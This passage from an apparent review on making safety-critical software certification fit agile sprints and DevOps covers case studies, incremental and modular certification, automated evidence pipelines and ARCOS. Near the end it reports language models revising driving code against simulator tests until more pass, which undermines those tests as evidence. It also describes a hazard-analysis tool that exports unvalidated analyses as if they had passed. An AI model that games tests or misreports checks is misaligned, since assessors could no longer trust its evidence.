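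The team regarded this as a good starting point, since the railway company normally takes years to develop and certify a safety-critical product. The team had not yet automated all its testing, so the ratio might improve. In the eighth sprint, regular retesting revealed that a change for one type of hardware had broken the software on others. But some incompatibilities emerged only when the team connected its software to systems that other groups were developing. The team then had to revise the work of several earlier sprints, and it had been unable to predict how much work this would take. The project aimed to find out how to build such a product and did not seek certification.

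The three-to-one ratio is a poor guide to other projects, because SIL 4 is an extreme case and the team was small. But it explains why two-week sprints were so hard for the Danish team. If checking took the same share of a sprint, the programmers would have had about two and a half working days left to write code.

### A firm with four employees

In the master's thesis *Agile Development of Applications as a Medical Device in a Small Enterprise* (University of Twente, 2021), van der Veen reports that about 80% of medical-device companies are small or very small. Such companies can hardly fill the ten roles in the SafeScrum method. Van der Veen combined most of the roles, cut the method's seven documents to three, and tried the result at a Dutch software firm with four employees.

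Three of them took part, with van der Veen as Scrum Master, another as product owner and the third responsible for reliability and safety. In two three-week sprints in 2020, they worked on an app to guide patients through recovery exercises after surgery for oesophageal cancer. The team put the app in the lowest risk class for medical software, reasoning that skipping the exercises would slow recovery but not cause harm.

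The paperwork was manageable, and the developers adapted to the process fairly easily, but they missed some steps. In the first sprint, they sometimes assigned several people to review a piece of code and sometimes nobody, so reviews were left until the end or forgotten. After the sprint, they agreed to name one reviewer for each change. A separate quality check also caught omissions. By the second sprint, tools had taken over most of that check, so the team asked whether the reviewer could do it too. The suggestion makes sense for a firm this small, but it would remove one of the few independent checks on the code.

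Van der Veen concludes that three people are too few, because the special roles left nobody free to concentrate on programming. Practitioners interviewed for the thesis estimated that regulatory work occupies about two full-time people in a team of five. Van der Veen therefore suggests a team of five, two of whom only write software, which is a large commitment for a firm with four employees.

The same practitioners said that short development cycles were possible, and all of them used some form of agile development for medical software. They complained that standards set out what must be in place but not how to achieve it. One had found that certification bodies gave more weight to documented decisions than to a fully documented process. If that is common, a small team could save effort by recording why it made each important choice and writing less about its routine. But this idea rests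 on one person's experience. The trial couldn't test it, because no certification body takes part at the lowest risk class, and the two sprints were meant to produce only a demonstration version.

### Automated driving

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have stronger reasons to update their software often than most of the teams above. Their vehicles encounter situations that nobody planned for, any of which may require a software change. Nouri and colleagues, from two Swedish universities and Volvo Cars, reviewed what researchers and companies had written about applying DevOps to automated driving. They also read the safety reports that 28 companies had published voluntarily at the invitation of the US road-safety regulator. They grouped the problems they found into 11 clusters and matched them with proposed solutions.

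The clusters cover almost every stage of the work. Safety specialists work apart from programmers, which causes misunderstandings and late releases, much as it did in Stuttgart. Each new feature changes the requirements, and engineers then update several hazard analyses by hand, using methods that may give inconsistent results. The range of traffic situations is too large to test on the road. Whenever the software changes, engineers also have to update the safety case and the analysis of what the change affects. Assessors tend to get involved when the other work is finished or nearly finished, and the release then waits for their review.

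Only one of these delays has a reported duration. Nouri and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Munk and Schweizer, which says that updating a safety case for a bug fix may take up to two weeks. A new feature, or an extension of the conditions in which the car may drive itself, would take longer. The robotaxi developer AutoX reported that simulation and other test equipment let it update its software within two days. These figures come from different organisations, but they suggest how a queue could form. If fixes arrived every two days and each needed two weeks of work on the safety case, one safety team could keep up with about one fix in seven.

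Fixing a bug may also be easier than correcting a flaw in the design. *Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024), a Chalmers University of Technology thesis, describes an accident in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, slowed down, and then moved forward again, dragging the person along. Investigators found no hardware or software failure. The system had misjudged the pedestrian's position and followed its design in a situation its designers had not foreseen. To prevent a similar accident, engineers would have to change how the car interprets and responds to a collision, which probably means reopening the hazard analysis and the requirements. We can infer little about how long that takes from a two-week allowance for correcting a line of code.

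Some companies describe fast internal cycles. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, tests its latest build each week against its current stable version and adopts the new one if the results show a significant improvement in safety. This rule is clear and has a concrete baseline, but a version can be safer on average and worse in a particular situation, so the comparison doesn't replace a hazard analysis. Nouri and colleagues also noticed that the companies' reports concentrate on testing and say little about requirements or safety analysis, where engineers decide what the tests should look for.

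The review is a useful overview of the problems people have written about, but it can't be used to rank them because its clusters don't show how many companies have each problem or how many weeks they lose to it. Some of the proposed solutions are in use, while others are ideas that nobody has tried in a full product.

### How near these teams came to frequent approved releases

Most of the teams managed to work in sprints. The table shows how much further they got.

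| Project | Sprint | What was at stake | Approval and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUMAS (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | 3 weeks | Regulatory records | Own quality staff approved releases; frequency unknown |
| Smart home (Wang and colleagues) | 3 weeks | Household hazards, in a student project | No outside safety approval |
| Medical device (Heeager and Nielsen) | 2 weeks | Patient safety | Still in development during the study |
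| Recovery app (van der Veen) | 3 weeks | Lowest medical risk class | Version for demonstration |
| Italian railway signalling | 4 weeks | Train accidents | Research project, not certified |

In these five projects, no outside body approved software that could seriously injure someone, let alone did so repeatedly at short intervals. The studies therefore provide evidence about the first two meanings of "frequent", iterative development and releasable code, but almost none about frequent approval or frequent release.

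The same delays recur in very different settings, and this is probably the most reliable result. Most often, checks slip past the end of the sprint. The Danish programmers postponed unit tests, the Dutch ones forgot reviews, and the students left hazards without mitigation. Even at QUMAS, the team carried problems from one sprint's audit into a later sprint and needed a hardening sprint before release. A team that defers its checks can appear to be developing quickly while its unfinished safety work piles up. Judging a claim about fast development therefore requires knowing what the team had completed at the end of a sprint, as well as how long the sprint was.

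Teams also tend to get safety knowledge late, because the expert sits in another room or the assessor comes at the end. Companies can reduce this delay fairly easily by putting a safety expert in the team and holding a planning meeting earlier, which takes some working hours but doesn't need a regulator's permission. The slow approval of high-level documents is harder to fix, since changing a hazard analysis quickly and carelessly would be worse than changing it slowly. Dependence on hardware and on other groups' systems may be the hardest to fix, because a software team can't remove it by improving its own process. QUMAS had an advantage here because it sold software on its own and didn't have to wait for a device.

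These studies are much weaker as evidence that agile methods make development faster or safer. People who had chosen the new method or were working with it reported nearly all the gains. QUMAS compared its new process with its memory of the old one. It had also changed its tools and its process together, so linking code to requirements automatically might have shortened its audits just as much under a waterfall process. No study compared a sprint-based team with a similar team using the V-model. The researchers often took part in the work they studied, as product owner in Stuttgart, Scrum Master at the Dutch firm and employees at QUMAS, which gave them a close view of the work but also a stake in its success.

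None of the studies reports the outcomes that matter most, namely how many faults reached users and whether anybody was harmed. For software with a demanding safety target, even a good accident record over a year or two would prove little, because accidents should be rare in any case. But companies could report before-and-after figures for more common events, such as faults found after release and objections by assessors, and for the number of days between finished code and approval. These figures would be more useful than further interviews with satisfied participants.

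Failures are probably also under-reported, so combining sprints with certification is likely to be harder than the published cases suggest. A company whose product failed certification after a switch to Scrum has little reason to invite researchers in, and might not agree to publication if it did. The Danish study, which describes the most serious problems, doesn't name the company, while QUMAS appears under its own name. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these are consistent with companies preferring to be associated with good news.

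## Reassessing only what a change affects

Sprints change when the checking happens, but a release still needs about as much of it. Incremental certification is meant to reduce that work by having engineers and assessors re-examine only the parts of the safety case that a change could have affected and keep the earlier verdict on everything else. Reapproval effort should then depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the system.

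*The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) was written on behalf of the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included five aerospace companies in Britain. The companies had found that the cost of recertifying any but the most trivial change depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The paper gives no figures, but if this is right, a company has good reason to save up its changes and certify them in batches instead of releasing them frequently.

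### From a changed filter to an updated argument

Incremental certification depends on change impact analysis. Most safety standards require this analysis but do not explain in detail how to do it, as *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) points out. A thorough analysis has about six steps. Suppose a car's brake pedal sensor gives noisy readings, and a programmer rewrites the software filter that smooths them.

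The engineers first establish what changed, which here is only the filter. They then follow the traceability links from the filter to the requirements it helps to meet, for example that the reading must stay within 2% of the pedal's true position. Next, they trace those requirements to the claims in the safety case. One claim might be that the car starts braking within a fifth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal. A filter adds some delay, so the engineers have to check this claim again.

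Next, they look for evidence that is no longer valid. A change can refute a claim or only undermine the evidence for it. Jaradat and Salameh make the same distinction in *A Safety-Centric Change Management Framework by Tailoring Agile and V-Model Processes*. Measurements of the old filter's delay describe software that is no longer in the car. Even if the new filter is faster, the engineers need new measurements to show it.

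Tools can find some outdated evidence automatically. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, describes a method in which each item of evidence carries a list of its inputs and their version numbers, and a tool flags any item whose inputs have since changed. With more information about where each input came from, the tool could also follow indirect links. For example, after a new life test of one component, it could flag the analysis of how that component fails, and then the fault analysis of the whole system.

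The fifth step is regression-test selection, or choosing which old tests to rerun. The engineers pick the tests that exercise the filter or could reveal that one of the reopened claims is false, and they write new tests for any new behaviour. They then update the argument with the new results and record why they did not reassess the other claims. The assessor needs that record as much as the test results, because most of the work saved comes from claims that nobody re-examined.

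A diagram of the safety argument makes it easier to find the claims a change may affect, but, as Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge, experts have to judge whether those claims are still true.

### Guarantees and partitions

This analysis is hard to keep small if any claim may depend on any part of the software. A modular safety case divides the argument into modules that roughly match the parts of the system. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly took the idea from software architecture, where programmers hide a component's internals behind a fixed interface.

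Each module guarantees certain properties, provided that other properties hold. The pedal-sensing module might guarantee an accurate reading every 10 milliseconds, provided that the processor gives it one millisecond of computing time in each cycle. The modules that use the reading rely only on that guarantee, so if it still holds after a programmer rewrites the module's whole filter, nobody needs to reassess them.

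The guarantees form a chain. The module that calculates the brake force depends on the pedal reading, and the module that moves the valves depends on the calculated force. If one dependency fails, the guarantees beyond it fail too. Fenn and colleagues also found that if one module's argument cites a particular claim in another's, a change to the second argument forces an edit to the first. In their method, the first argument instead cites a separate contract that names the supporting claim, so engineers have to update only the contract.

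Modules also need partitioning, which keeps one component from disturbing another. Typically, the operating system gives each component its own memory and a fixed share of the processor's time, and lets components communicate only through channels the designers have set up. A fault in the car's maintenance log then can't overwrite the pedal reading or use up the time needed to calculate it. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural Considerations in the Certification of Modular Systems*, say that a modular safety case relies on designers having established such segregation. Without it, a fault anywhere on the processor could break a module's guarantee.

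The protection can also be narrower than it looks. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give a simplified example in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*. One module needs assurance that programs can't communicate in unintended ways. Another module supplies a claim about partitioning, but a note further down in its argument limits the claim to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who compared only the main claims would wrongly treat a program in a third partition as protected, so the contract between the modules has to include such limits.

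### Two changes to a braking system

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the type of change matters. A braking system has five modules and a safety case with 40 claims. All five run on one processor, which repeats its work every 10 milliseconds.

| Module | Claims | Reopened by the new pedal filter | Reopened by a longer cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensing | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Wheel-speed sensing | 7 | 0 | 4 |
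| Brake-force calculation | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Valve control | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-diagnosis | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 25 |

The first change, the new pedal filter, requires 300 lines of code, but the module still delivers an accurate reading in every cycle and still takes only one millisecond. The engineers reassess only the six claims about pedal sensing, not the other 34.

The second change adds 30 lines to the self-diagnosis module. The new check doesn't fit into the time available, so the engineers lengthen the cycle from 10 to 12 milliseconds. Every module now receives its inputs less often, and 19 claims outside the self-diagnosis module depended on the old timing, including the claim that the system releases a locked wheel before the car starts to skid. The second change is a tenth as long as the first but reopens four times as many claims. Engineers therefore have to measure the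 size of a change by the number of dependencies it touches.

Suppose a full assessment takes six weeks, as in the earlier queue example, and reassessment time is proportional to the number of claims affected. Reassessing the new filter would then take about a week, and reassessing the longer cycle nearly four weeks. With a release every three weeks, one team of assessors could finish the filter in time but not the longer cycle.

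Some work stays the same whatever changed, such as the final validation that the European rail standard requires. If such work takes two of the six weeks, the filter takes 2.6 weeks and the longer cycle takes 4.5. One team could then keep up with 17 releases a year only if at most four of them altered something shared.

### One measured saving

Britain's Ministry of Defence paid the avionics group to write a modular safety case for the mission computer software of a real aircraft. The group wrote it in parallel with the conventional safety case, so the aircraft project ran little risk. The engineers first listed changes that were likely over the aircraft's life, including new requirements from the ministry or the aircrew, fixes for known faults and the replacement of obsolete hardware. They then placed the module boundaries to contain those changes as well as possible.

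Fenn and colleagues concluded that the modular approach was feasible for this kind of computer. But the trial covered only writing the modular case. The group was still developing the incremental step, in which engineers use the modules to recertify a change, so the trial did not measure the saving. Years later, Jaradat and colleagues applied the group's process to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. They found that the process lacked detailed guidance on handling the impact of a change, which is the part that should save the money, and proposed extensions to fill the gap.

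Companies usually complete a change impact analysis before they start programming, when they know least about the change, and then don't return to it. In *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software* (2014), SafeScrum's inventors, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues, proposed starting with a short analysis of a group of changes and doing the rest during the sprints. At each planning meeting, the team asks whether the detailed requirements and design could affect safety, and it asks the same about the result at the sprint review. It records both answers in a report that grows with the software and goes to the assessor.

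They expected six benefits, including an earlier start and a more complete analysis, but described the method as "conceptual and not yet applied in industry", and two pilot projects had only just begun. They had good reason to expect a better analysis, because programmers often discover a dependency while writing the code. However, the method requires only a brief analysis and a written reason when a developer classifies a change as simple, and a change that lengthens a shared cycle by two milliseconds could easily look simple.

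*Incremental Common Criteria Certification Processes using DevSecOps Practices* (Dupont, Ginis and colleagues, 2021) shows in more detail how an impact analysis narrows what must be reassessed. It uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. Its example is a firewall that protects the radio messages exchanged within a platoon, a group of vehicles that follow a leader. A new version of the firewall contains four changes.

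The researchers started with eight security requirements. A table of traceability links connected six of them to the two parts of the firewall, so the researchers set aside the other two requirements. They then checked each change against the requirements linked to the part it touched, which gave 12 combinations. They judged that only one change, a faster way of matching ranges of network addresses, affected any requirements. It affected four, so evaluators would have to reassess half of the original eight.

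The study illustrates only the impact analysis. Nobody re-evaluated the four requirements, so the study doesn't measure any time or money saved. An engineer still has to complete the reasons for each judgement by hand. If the links between components and requirements change, the whole product needs recertification, so the method doesn't help a company that reorganises its code.

The only saving measured in these trials was in test time. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) simulated seven types of vehicle on 22 stretches of road, with software for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Before any update, they scored each test by how close the vehicle came to breaking a requirement, such as staying at least 20 metres behind the car in front. If all seven vehicles had similar scores on a stretch of road, then after an update they reran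 only the test with the worst score and assumed the other vehicles would pass or fail with it. They tried five updates, one at a time, and varied how similar the scores had to be. The table gives the results at the setting that saved the most time.

| Update | Failing tests | Failing tests missed | Test time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control with 10% of its braking force | 46 | 7 | 26% |
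| Cruise control with a shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 | 1 | 26% |
| Lane keeping with 10% of its steering capability | 33 | 6 | 30% |
| Lane keeping that plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 | 17 | 30% |
| Lane keeping with a weakened signal about the curve ahead | 7 | 0 | 30% |

The savings are about four hours for a cruise-control update and three for a lane-keeping update. For the cruise-control updates, a more cautious setting found every failing test and still saved some time. But the researchers could tell which settings were safe because they had already run all the tests, and an engineer with a new update wouldn't know this without doing the same.

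The missed failures are less serious because every reduced set still contained at least one failing test, which is enough to stop a release. But engineers who fix the failures they can see and then rerun the same reduced set might get a clean result while other failures remain. These updates were also crude, since cutting the brakes to a tenth of their force is bound to cause failures. A subtle fault might cause only one or two tests to fail, and the method could leave those tests out.

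Bombarda and colleagues also tried running all the tests, starting with those that had come closest to failing. The first failure appeared after three tests on average, compared with about five in random order. An older method, which starts with the tests that produced abrupt jumps in the vehicle's signals, needed fewer than two. Reordering loses no information, but it saves time only when the update is faulty, because engineers have to run every test to find out that an update is sound.

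### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All of these methods assume that engineers know what depends on what, but there are good reasons to doubt this. De la Vara and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners from 28 countries who had analysed how changes affected safety evidence. They had most often done this entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was a lack of adequate tools. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (2014), a longer report on the survey, found that neither more experience nor more automation seemed to help much in avoiding difficulties, so they may not solve the problem.

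Stålhane and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers tended to analyse changes by intuition and many failed to predict the full impact. The avionics group also identified its dependencies by hand. It considered this adequate for the level of assurance it needed, but said higher-risk systems would require a more formal approach.

The Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed about 40 seconds after take-off in 1996, is the standard example of a missed dependency. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but on the new rocket it failed when converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. According to Jaradat and colleagues, the developers had concentrated on more complex parts and paid no attention to the old code or the assumptions behind it. An impact analysis that starts from changed lines of code would also have missed the problem, because the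 important change was to the rocket rather than the software.

The firewall study may contain a smaller example. One of the two requirements that the researchers set aside is that a vehicle must receive emergency-braking messages from the rest of the platoon. Their table links this requirement only to the component that handles the messages. But the messages presumably also pass through the firewall, where a mistake in matching network addresses could block them. If so, the researchers excluded the requirement most directly related to safety because their table allowed only one component per requirement. The example was meant to illustrate a process, and a real evaluator might have noticed the omission. Still, it is an easy one to make, and everyone who later used the table would repeat it.

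Shared resources are difficult for a similar reason. Partitioning protects the memory and processor time that designers thought to divide, but two components may also share a sensor, a power supply or a network cable. *Using Multi-Viewpoint Contracts for Negotiation of Embedded Software Updates* (2016) proposes contracts that cover timing and security as well as function, so that a vehicle could check whether an update is safe in its own configuration. Such a contract would probably catch the longer braking cycle, but it would catch a new routine that overheats the processor only if somebody had thought to include a heat limit.

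Small changes can also add up. The safety valve in the first example had to open within two seconds and took 1.7. Suppose each of seven releases adds 0.05 seconds. If engineers compare each version only with the one before, they may reasonably call every increase negligible, but the seventh brings the total to 2.05 seconds and makes the claim false. Engineers can prevent this drift by putting a fixed number in the guarantee and measuring every version against it.

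Mistakes in the analysis accumulate too, because later analyses rely on earlier ones. If each impact analysis has a 2% chance of overlooking a claim that the change has made false, then after three years with 17 releases a year, the chance that at least one false claim remains in the safety case is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵¹).

### Checking the whole system anyway

End-to-end tests are one way to address this problem. Testers press the brake pedal and measure when the car slows down, regardless of what the traceability table lists. Such a test can reveal a dependency nobody knew about, and it would have caught the slow drift of the valve. But it covers only the situations the testers chose, and it can't demonstrate failure rates as low as the higher safety levels require. The effort involved also depends on the size of the system, so it doesn't shrink when the change is small.

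The other reply is to reassess everything at intervals. In the 2% example, doing this once a year would keep the chance of a remaining false claim below about 30%, if the reassessment found every mistake. It would also take up assessors' time. With two weeks of fixed work per release, the team that could handle four shared changes a year could then handle only two.

A company could use full reassessments to measure how reliable its impact analyses are. It could count the false claims that each reassessment uncovers, then reassess less often if it finds none and more often if it finds several. This would be much better than choosing an interval by habit. The count would also be the most direct evidence of whether incremental certification is safe, but none of the trials reported one.

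## Producing safety evidence automatically in the delivery pipeline

Change impact analysis narrows down what engineers must reassess, but someone still has to rerun the tests, update the fault analysis and attach the results to the safety case. Several research groups have tried to build delivery pipelines that do these tasks automatically and block a release if any evidence is missing or out of date, which should reduce the labour in each assessment. Most of this research consists of prototypes and demonstrations, which can show that a step is technically possible but not that an assessor would accept the result.

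### One change, from code to release decision

The pressure vessel from the first example shows what such a pipeline could do. A half-second filter made its valve miss the two-second limit.

The pipeline first builds the program and labels it, for example as version 4.2, so that every later result refers to exactly this code. A static analyser checks the code, without running it, for mistakes such as variables with no starting value. The pipeline then runs the tests and measures their coverage, which is how much of the code they run. No test reaches the lines that handle a broken sensor, so the programmer has to add one. The new filter passes everything so far because its tests treat the half-second wait as correct.

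Next, the pipeline runs the program against a simulated vessel and records a software delay of 0.8 seconds. It also regenerates the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine to burst the vessel. The tree has a new branch because a noisy sensor's readings may never stay steady for half a second, and the valve may then never open. Finally, the pipeline follows the links from the filter to the safety claims and checks whether each claim still has the evidence it needs. The claims must be machine-readable for this to work.

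| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | The valve opens within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar |
| Required evidence | Worst-case delays of the sensor, the software and the valve, each with a link to its test record |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Validity condition | The three delays total less than 2 seconds; the software delay comes from version 4.2; the sensor and valve delays come from the installed models and are less than a year old |

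The delays now total 2.2 seconds (0.2 for the sensor, 0.8 for the software and 1.2 for the valve), so the condition is false and the pipeline blocks the release. If the simulation had not run, the condition would have failed because the newest software delay belonged to version 4.1. After the programmer shortens the filter to a tenth of a second, the total falls to 1.8 seconds and version 4.3 passes.

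A human reviewer then decides whether the new branch of the fault tree is acceptable. The reviewer may ask for a limit on how long the filter can wait. Adding that limit is another change, so it goes through the pipeline from the start. Once the reviewer is satisfied, someone with the authority to approve releases decides whether to release the update.

The pipeline caught the mistake only because someone had written a condition on the sum of the three delays. If the claim had required only that the timing tests pass, the pipeline would have accepted version 4.2.

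### Regenerating the fault analysis

Building the fault tree is probably the hardest of these stages to automate. In Zeller's proposal from Siemens, each component has its own small fault tree, which shows how failures inside it or at its inputs cause failures at its outputs. For hardware, engineers keep a library of trees for every part, down to resistors and transistors. For software, a tool derives the tree from a design model, such as a diagram of the program's states. Another tool joins the small trees according to the system's architecture. When engineers change the design, the tools can rebuild the whole analysis.

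The pipeline would also generate tests from the tree. If a late sensor reading could keep the valve closed, a test delays the reading and checks how the system responds. The test uses data probes, small components that watch or alter values inside the running system. The results go into a safety case built from linked models instead of documents, so a tool can look for gaps in it and produce the assessor's paperwork.

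People still identify the hazards, derive the safety requirements and write the basic structure of the argument, and independent assessors still review the result. Zeller suggests that engineers might one day find hazards automatically by simulating the system together with the people around it, but the proposed pipeline starts from a manual hazard analysis. The proposal combines methods from earlier papers and reports no trial of the complete pipeline on a product and no measured saving. It also depends on detailed design models, so if programmers edit the code without updating the model, the regenerated tree won't match the current program.

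In 2016, Vöst and Wagner (BMW and the University of Stuttgart) raised concerns about a similar mismatch, this one between the code and the safety analysis. They thought SafeScrum's two backlogs could cause it, because a team might schedule a code change and the matching analysis change at different times. They proposed covering both changes in one work item and requiring programmers who change safety-relevant code to update the analysis before merging. The programming tool could help by listing the hazards that the edited lines might affect.

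This makes every programmer partly responsible for safety analysis. Vöst and Wagner acknowledged that programmers may lack the training and settle for a good guess, and wanted safety engineers to keep maintaining the analysis of the whole system. Their paper concerns car software in general and reports no trial. Tools could already generate some tests from a hazard analysis, but nobody had automated every step from a changed safety requirement to a finished test.

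### Safety claims that a program can run

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, built part of such a system for automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to an empty space. The main safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

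The researchers wrote the safety argument as rules in a logic language. The car counts as safe if its requirements are valid, its components are safe and the system as a whole is safe, and further rules break down each of these claims. The Evidential Tool Bus, the software that executes the rules, runs whichever tool can supply the evidence for a claim and stores the result. If engineers change a requirement, the software re-establishes the claims that depend directly on it. It re-establishes indirectly affected claims only if the new evidence differs from the old. This would be useful for the parking system, because its object detector is a trained model that engineers expect to retrain after release.

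The demonstration connected one test tool, OpenSBT, which searches for simulated situations in which the car fails. People wrote the rules and checked them by hand. This was manageable for simple arguments, but a complete safety case could need far more rules. The researchers didn't measure time or cost.

They also say that they did not prove the individual claims. This matters because their printed program runs OpenSBT, saves the failing scenarios and records the claim about scenario testing as established, without checking how many scenarios failed. A real project would presumably add that check. Without it, the database could list complete, up-to-date evidence that the car hits pedestrians as support for a claim that the car is safe.

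*A Continuous Certification Methodology for DevOps* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2019) reports timings from a cloud computing trial of a scheme for certifying that outsiders can't read data on its way to and from an application. A certification authority signs a template in advance. The template lists the checks for each stage of the pipeline and the condition for moving on to the next stage, and the pipeline stops if a condition isn't met. People still write the requirements and link them to the code.

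The researchers tested the scheme on the application's gateway, which receives requests from outside. A complete run took about nine minutes (554 seconds) on average. The certification framework accounted for 72 seconds of that, or less than 13%, not counting the checks themselves. The checks found 131 vulnerabilities, six of which had a moderate or high impact. One of the six, in the cloud platform's configuration, could have given an attacker extra privileges.

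These results are useful for security, where tools can search for many known types of weakness. The hazards of a particular valve or car are less standardised, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a similar scheme would work for safety. The researchers also didn't compare the nine minutes with the time a conventional certification would take.

The conditions in such a template also need careful review. In the researchers' example, the configuration stage passes if either a security benchmark or a simulated attack gives a good result, so a release could go ahead after failing the simulated attack. That rule may be reasonable, but if it isn't, the pipeline would still apply it to every release.

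### ARCOS and the assessor's work

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to automate the evaluation of evidence as well as its production. According to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, human evaluators receive more evidence than they can handle, so their evaluations may be superficial, incomplete or unacceptably long. They also interpret vague requirements differently from one another and re-evaluate the same component in every system that uses it.

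In a press release promoting the $10.5 million project it led in the programme, GE (2022) stated that recertifying modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million. A GE researcher quoted in Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022) hoped that, in the best case, engineers would propose a change in the morning and have "approval for flight by lunchtime".

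Different ARCOS teams worked on different parts of the problem. *DesCert* (Navas, Biatek and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of developing new software in which the design process itself generates evidence. The evidence goes into RACK, a database that combines records from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems and checks that they follow its rules (Vanderbilt ISIS, *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*).

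Another project, CLARISSA, checks the argument itself. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. Each claim states that an object has a property in an environment, for example that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. Engineers then write rules about which claims belong together. One rule requires the safety case to contain three results before it can claim that testing conforms to the aviation software standard. Another requires every assessment to be complete, and the tool reported that this property was missing for the security assessment. The tool can also find contradictions, such as a claim that a system has no vulnerabilities alongside a claim that it has residual security risks.

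Once engineers have written such rules, the tool can apply them to every later version of the safety case with little extra work. But writing the rules takes domain knowledge, and describing every claim in the required form is tedious. The team added a language model to help with the descriptions, but its support was still limited.

The rules also can't establish that the argument is right. *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues) distinguishes a valid argument, whose steps fit together, from a sound one, whose steps and evidence are also credible. A tool can check much of an argument's validity, but human evaluators have to attest to its soundness by confirming that the evidence is strong enough, that each step's justification holds and that the remaining risks are negligible.

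Suppose the valve's delay of 1.2 seconds was measured on a new, clean valve, while the one in the plant has collected deposits for ten months. The measurement meets the validity condition because it is less than a year old and comes from the right model. The claim may still be false, and a tool could detect this only if somebody had thought to require measurements on used valves.

Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases, but no time savings. In June 2024, a DARPA official quoted in C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024) said ARCOS was still working on automatic evaluation. Many of the programme's tools are now available to other engineers, according to Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*. A real aircraft change approved in weeks instead of a year would be much stronger evidence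 of success, but neither DARPA's nor Vanderbilt's account of the programme includes such a case.

The European project AMASS tried its assurance tools in eleven industrial case studies from six fields, according to CORDIS, the European Union's website for research results. But the project was reporting its own success, and a tool can work in a case study without making certification faster.

### Language models as drafters of hazard analyses

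All these pipelines need a hazard analysis to start from. Researchers have recently tried to speed up that step with language models. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), which Volvo Cars supported, divides hazard analysis into smaller tasks and gives a language model separate instructions for each. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the output of the first version. Four experts at a carmaker then tried an improved version on an unpublished function of their own.

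Using an unpublished function was a sensible precaution. A language model may have been trained on published analyses of well-known functions such as automatic emergency braking, so a good result on one of those could reflect memorization. The output mostly met the study's quality criteria, but it included irrelevant and wrongly worded requirements. The models also misinterpreted specialist terms and had trouble with diagrams. The experts found the system useful but considered human review absolutely necessary.

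*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of nine language models at rating car hazards. The models rated cases from a set of 3,000 that the researchers had collected from industrial car projects, all concerning a vehicle producing unrequested drive force. Engineers had rated each case on the car industry's scale, which runs from A to D (the most demanding). A rating of QM means that the hazard needs no safety level and ordinary quality management is enough.

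The most accurate model agreed with the engineers in 53% of cases. The most worrying mistake is rating a hazard QM when it needs a safety level. The table shows how often the nine models together made this mistake.

| Engineers' rating | Wrongly rated QM when the models saw worked examples | Wrongly rated QM when the models also had to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Any level from A to C | 14.9% | 41.0% |
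| C, the highest in the collection | 10.8% | 39.2% |

Such a mistake at the start could make the rest of the pipeline ineffective. If a hazard is wrongly rated QM, engineers may write no safety requirement for it. Every later stage can then pass because there is no claim about that hazard to check.

Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time before settling their differences. Reviewing existing analyses probably made agreement easier, but the gap is still large. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions of hazards and are weak mainly at rating them, which looks generous. The models usually identified the people at risk correctly, but their best score for explaining how the situation leads to the hazardous event was 0.2 out of 1. The collection covers only one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better, so these figures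 are not a lasting limit.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool based on language models. Its developers ran the tool on itself, and the resulting list of hazards includes a fabricated or misapplied safety standard, an unvalidated analysis that the tool exports as if it had passed, and undisclosed differences between runs. These differences are especially a problem for certification, because an assessor who repeats an analysis may get a different list.

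Nouri also used language models to write driving software. A simulator ran the code through test scenarios and reported the failures to the model, which then tried again. This loop increased the number of tests passed by 9.2%. It is a good way to improve a draft, but it makes those tests less useful as safety evidence because the model has corrected the code to pass them. A safety case would need tests that the loop did not use.

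### Tools that could hide a fault

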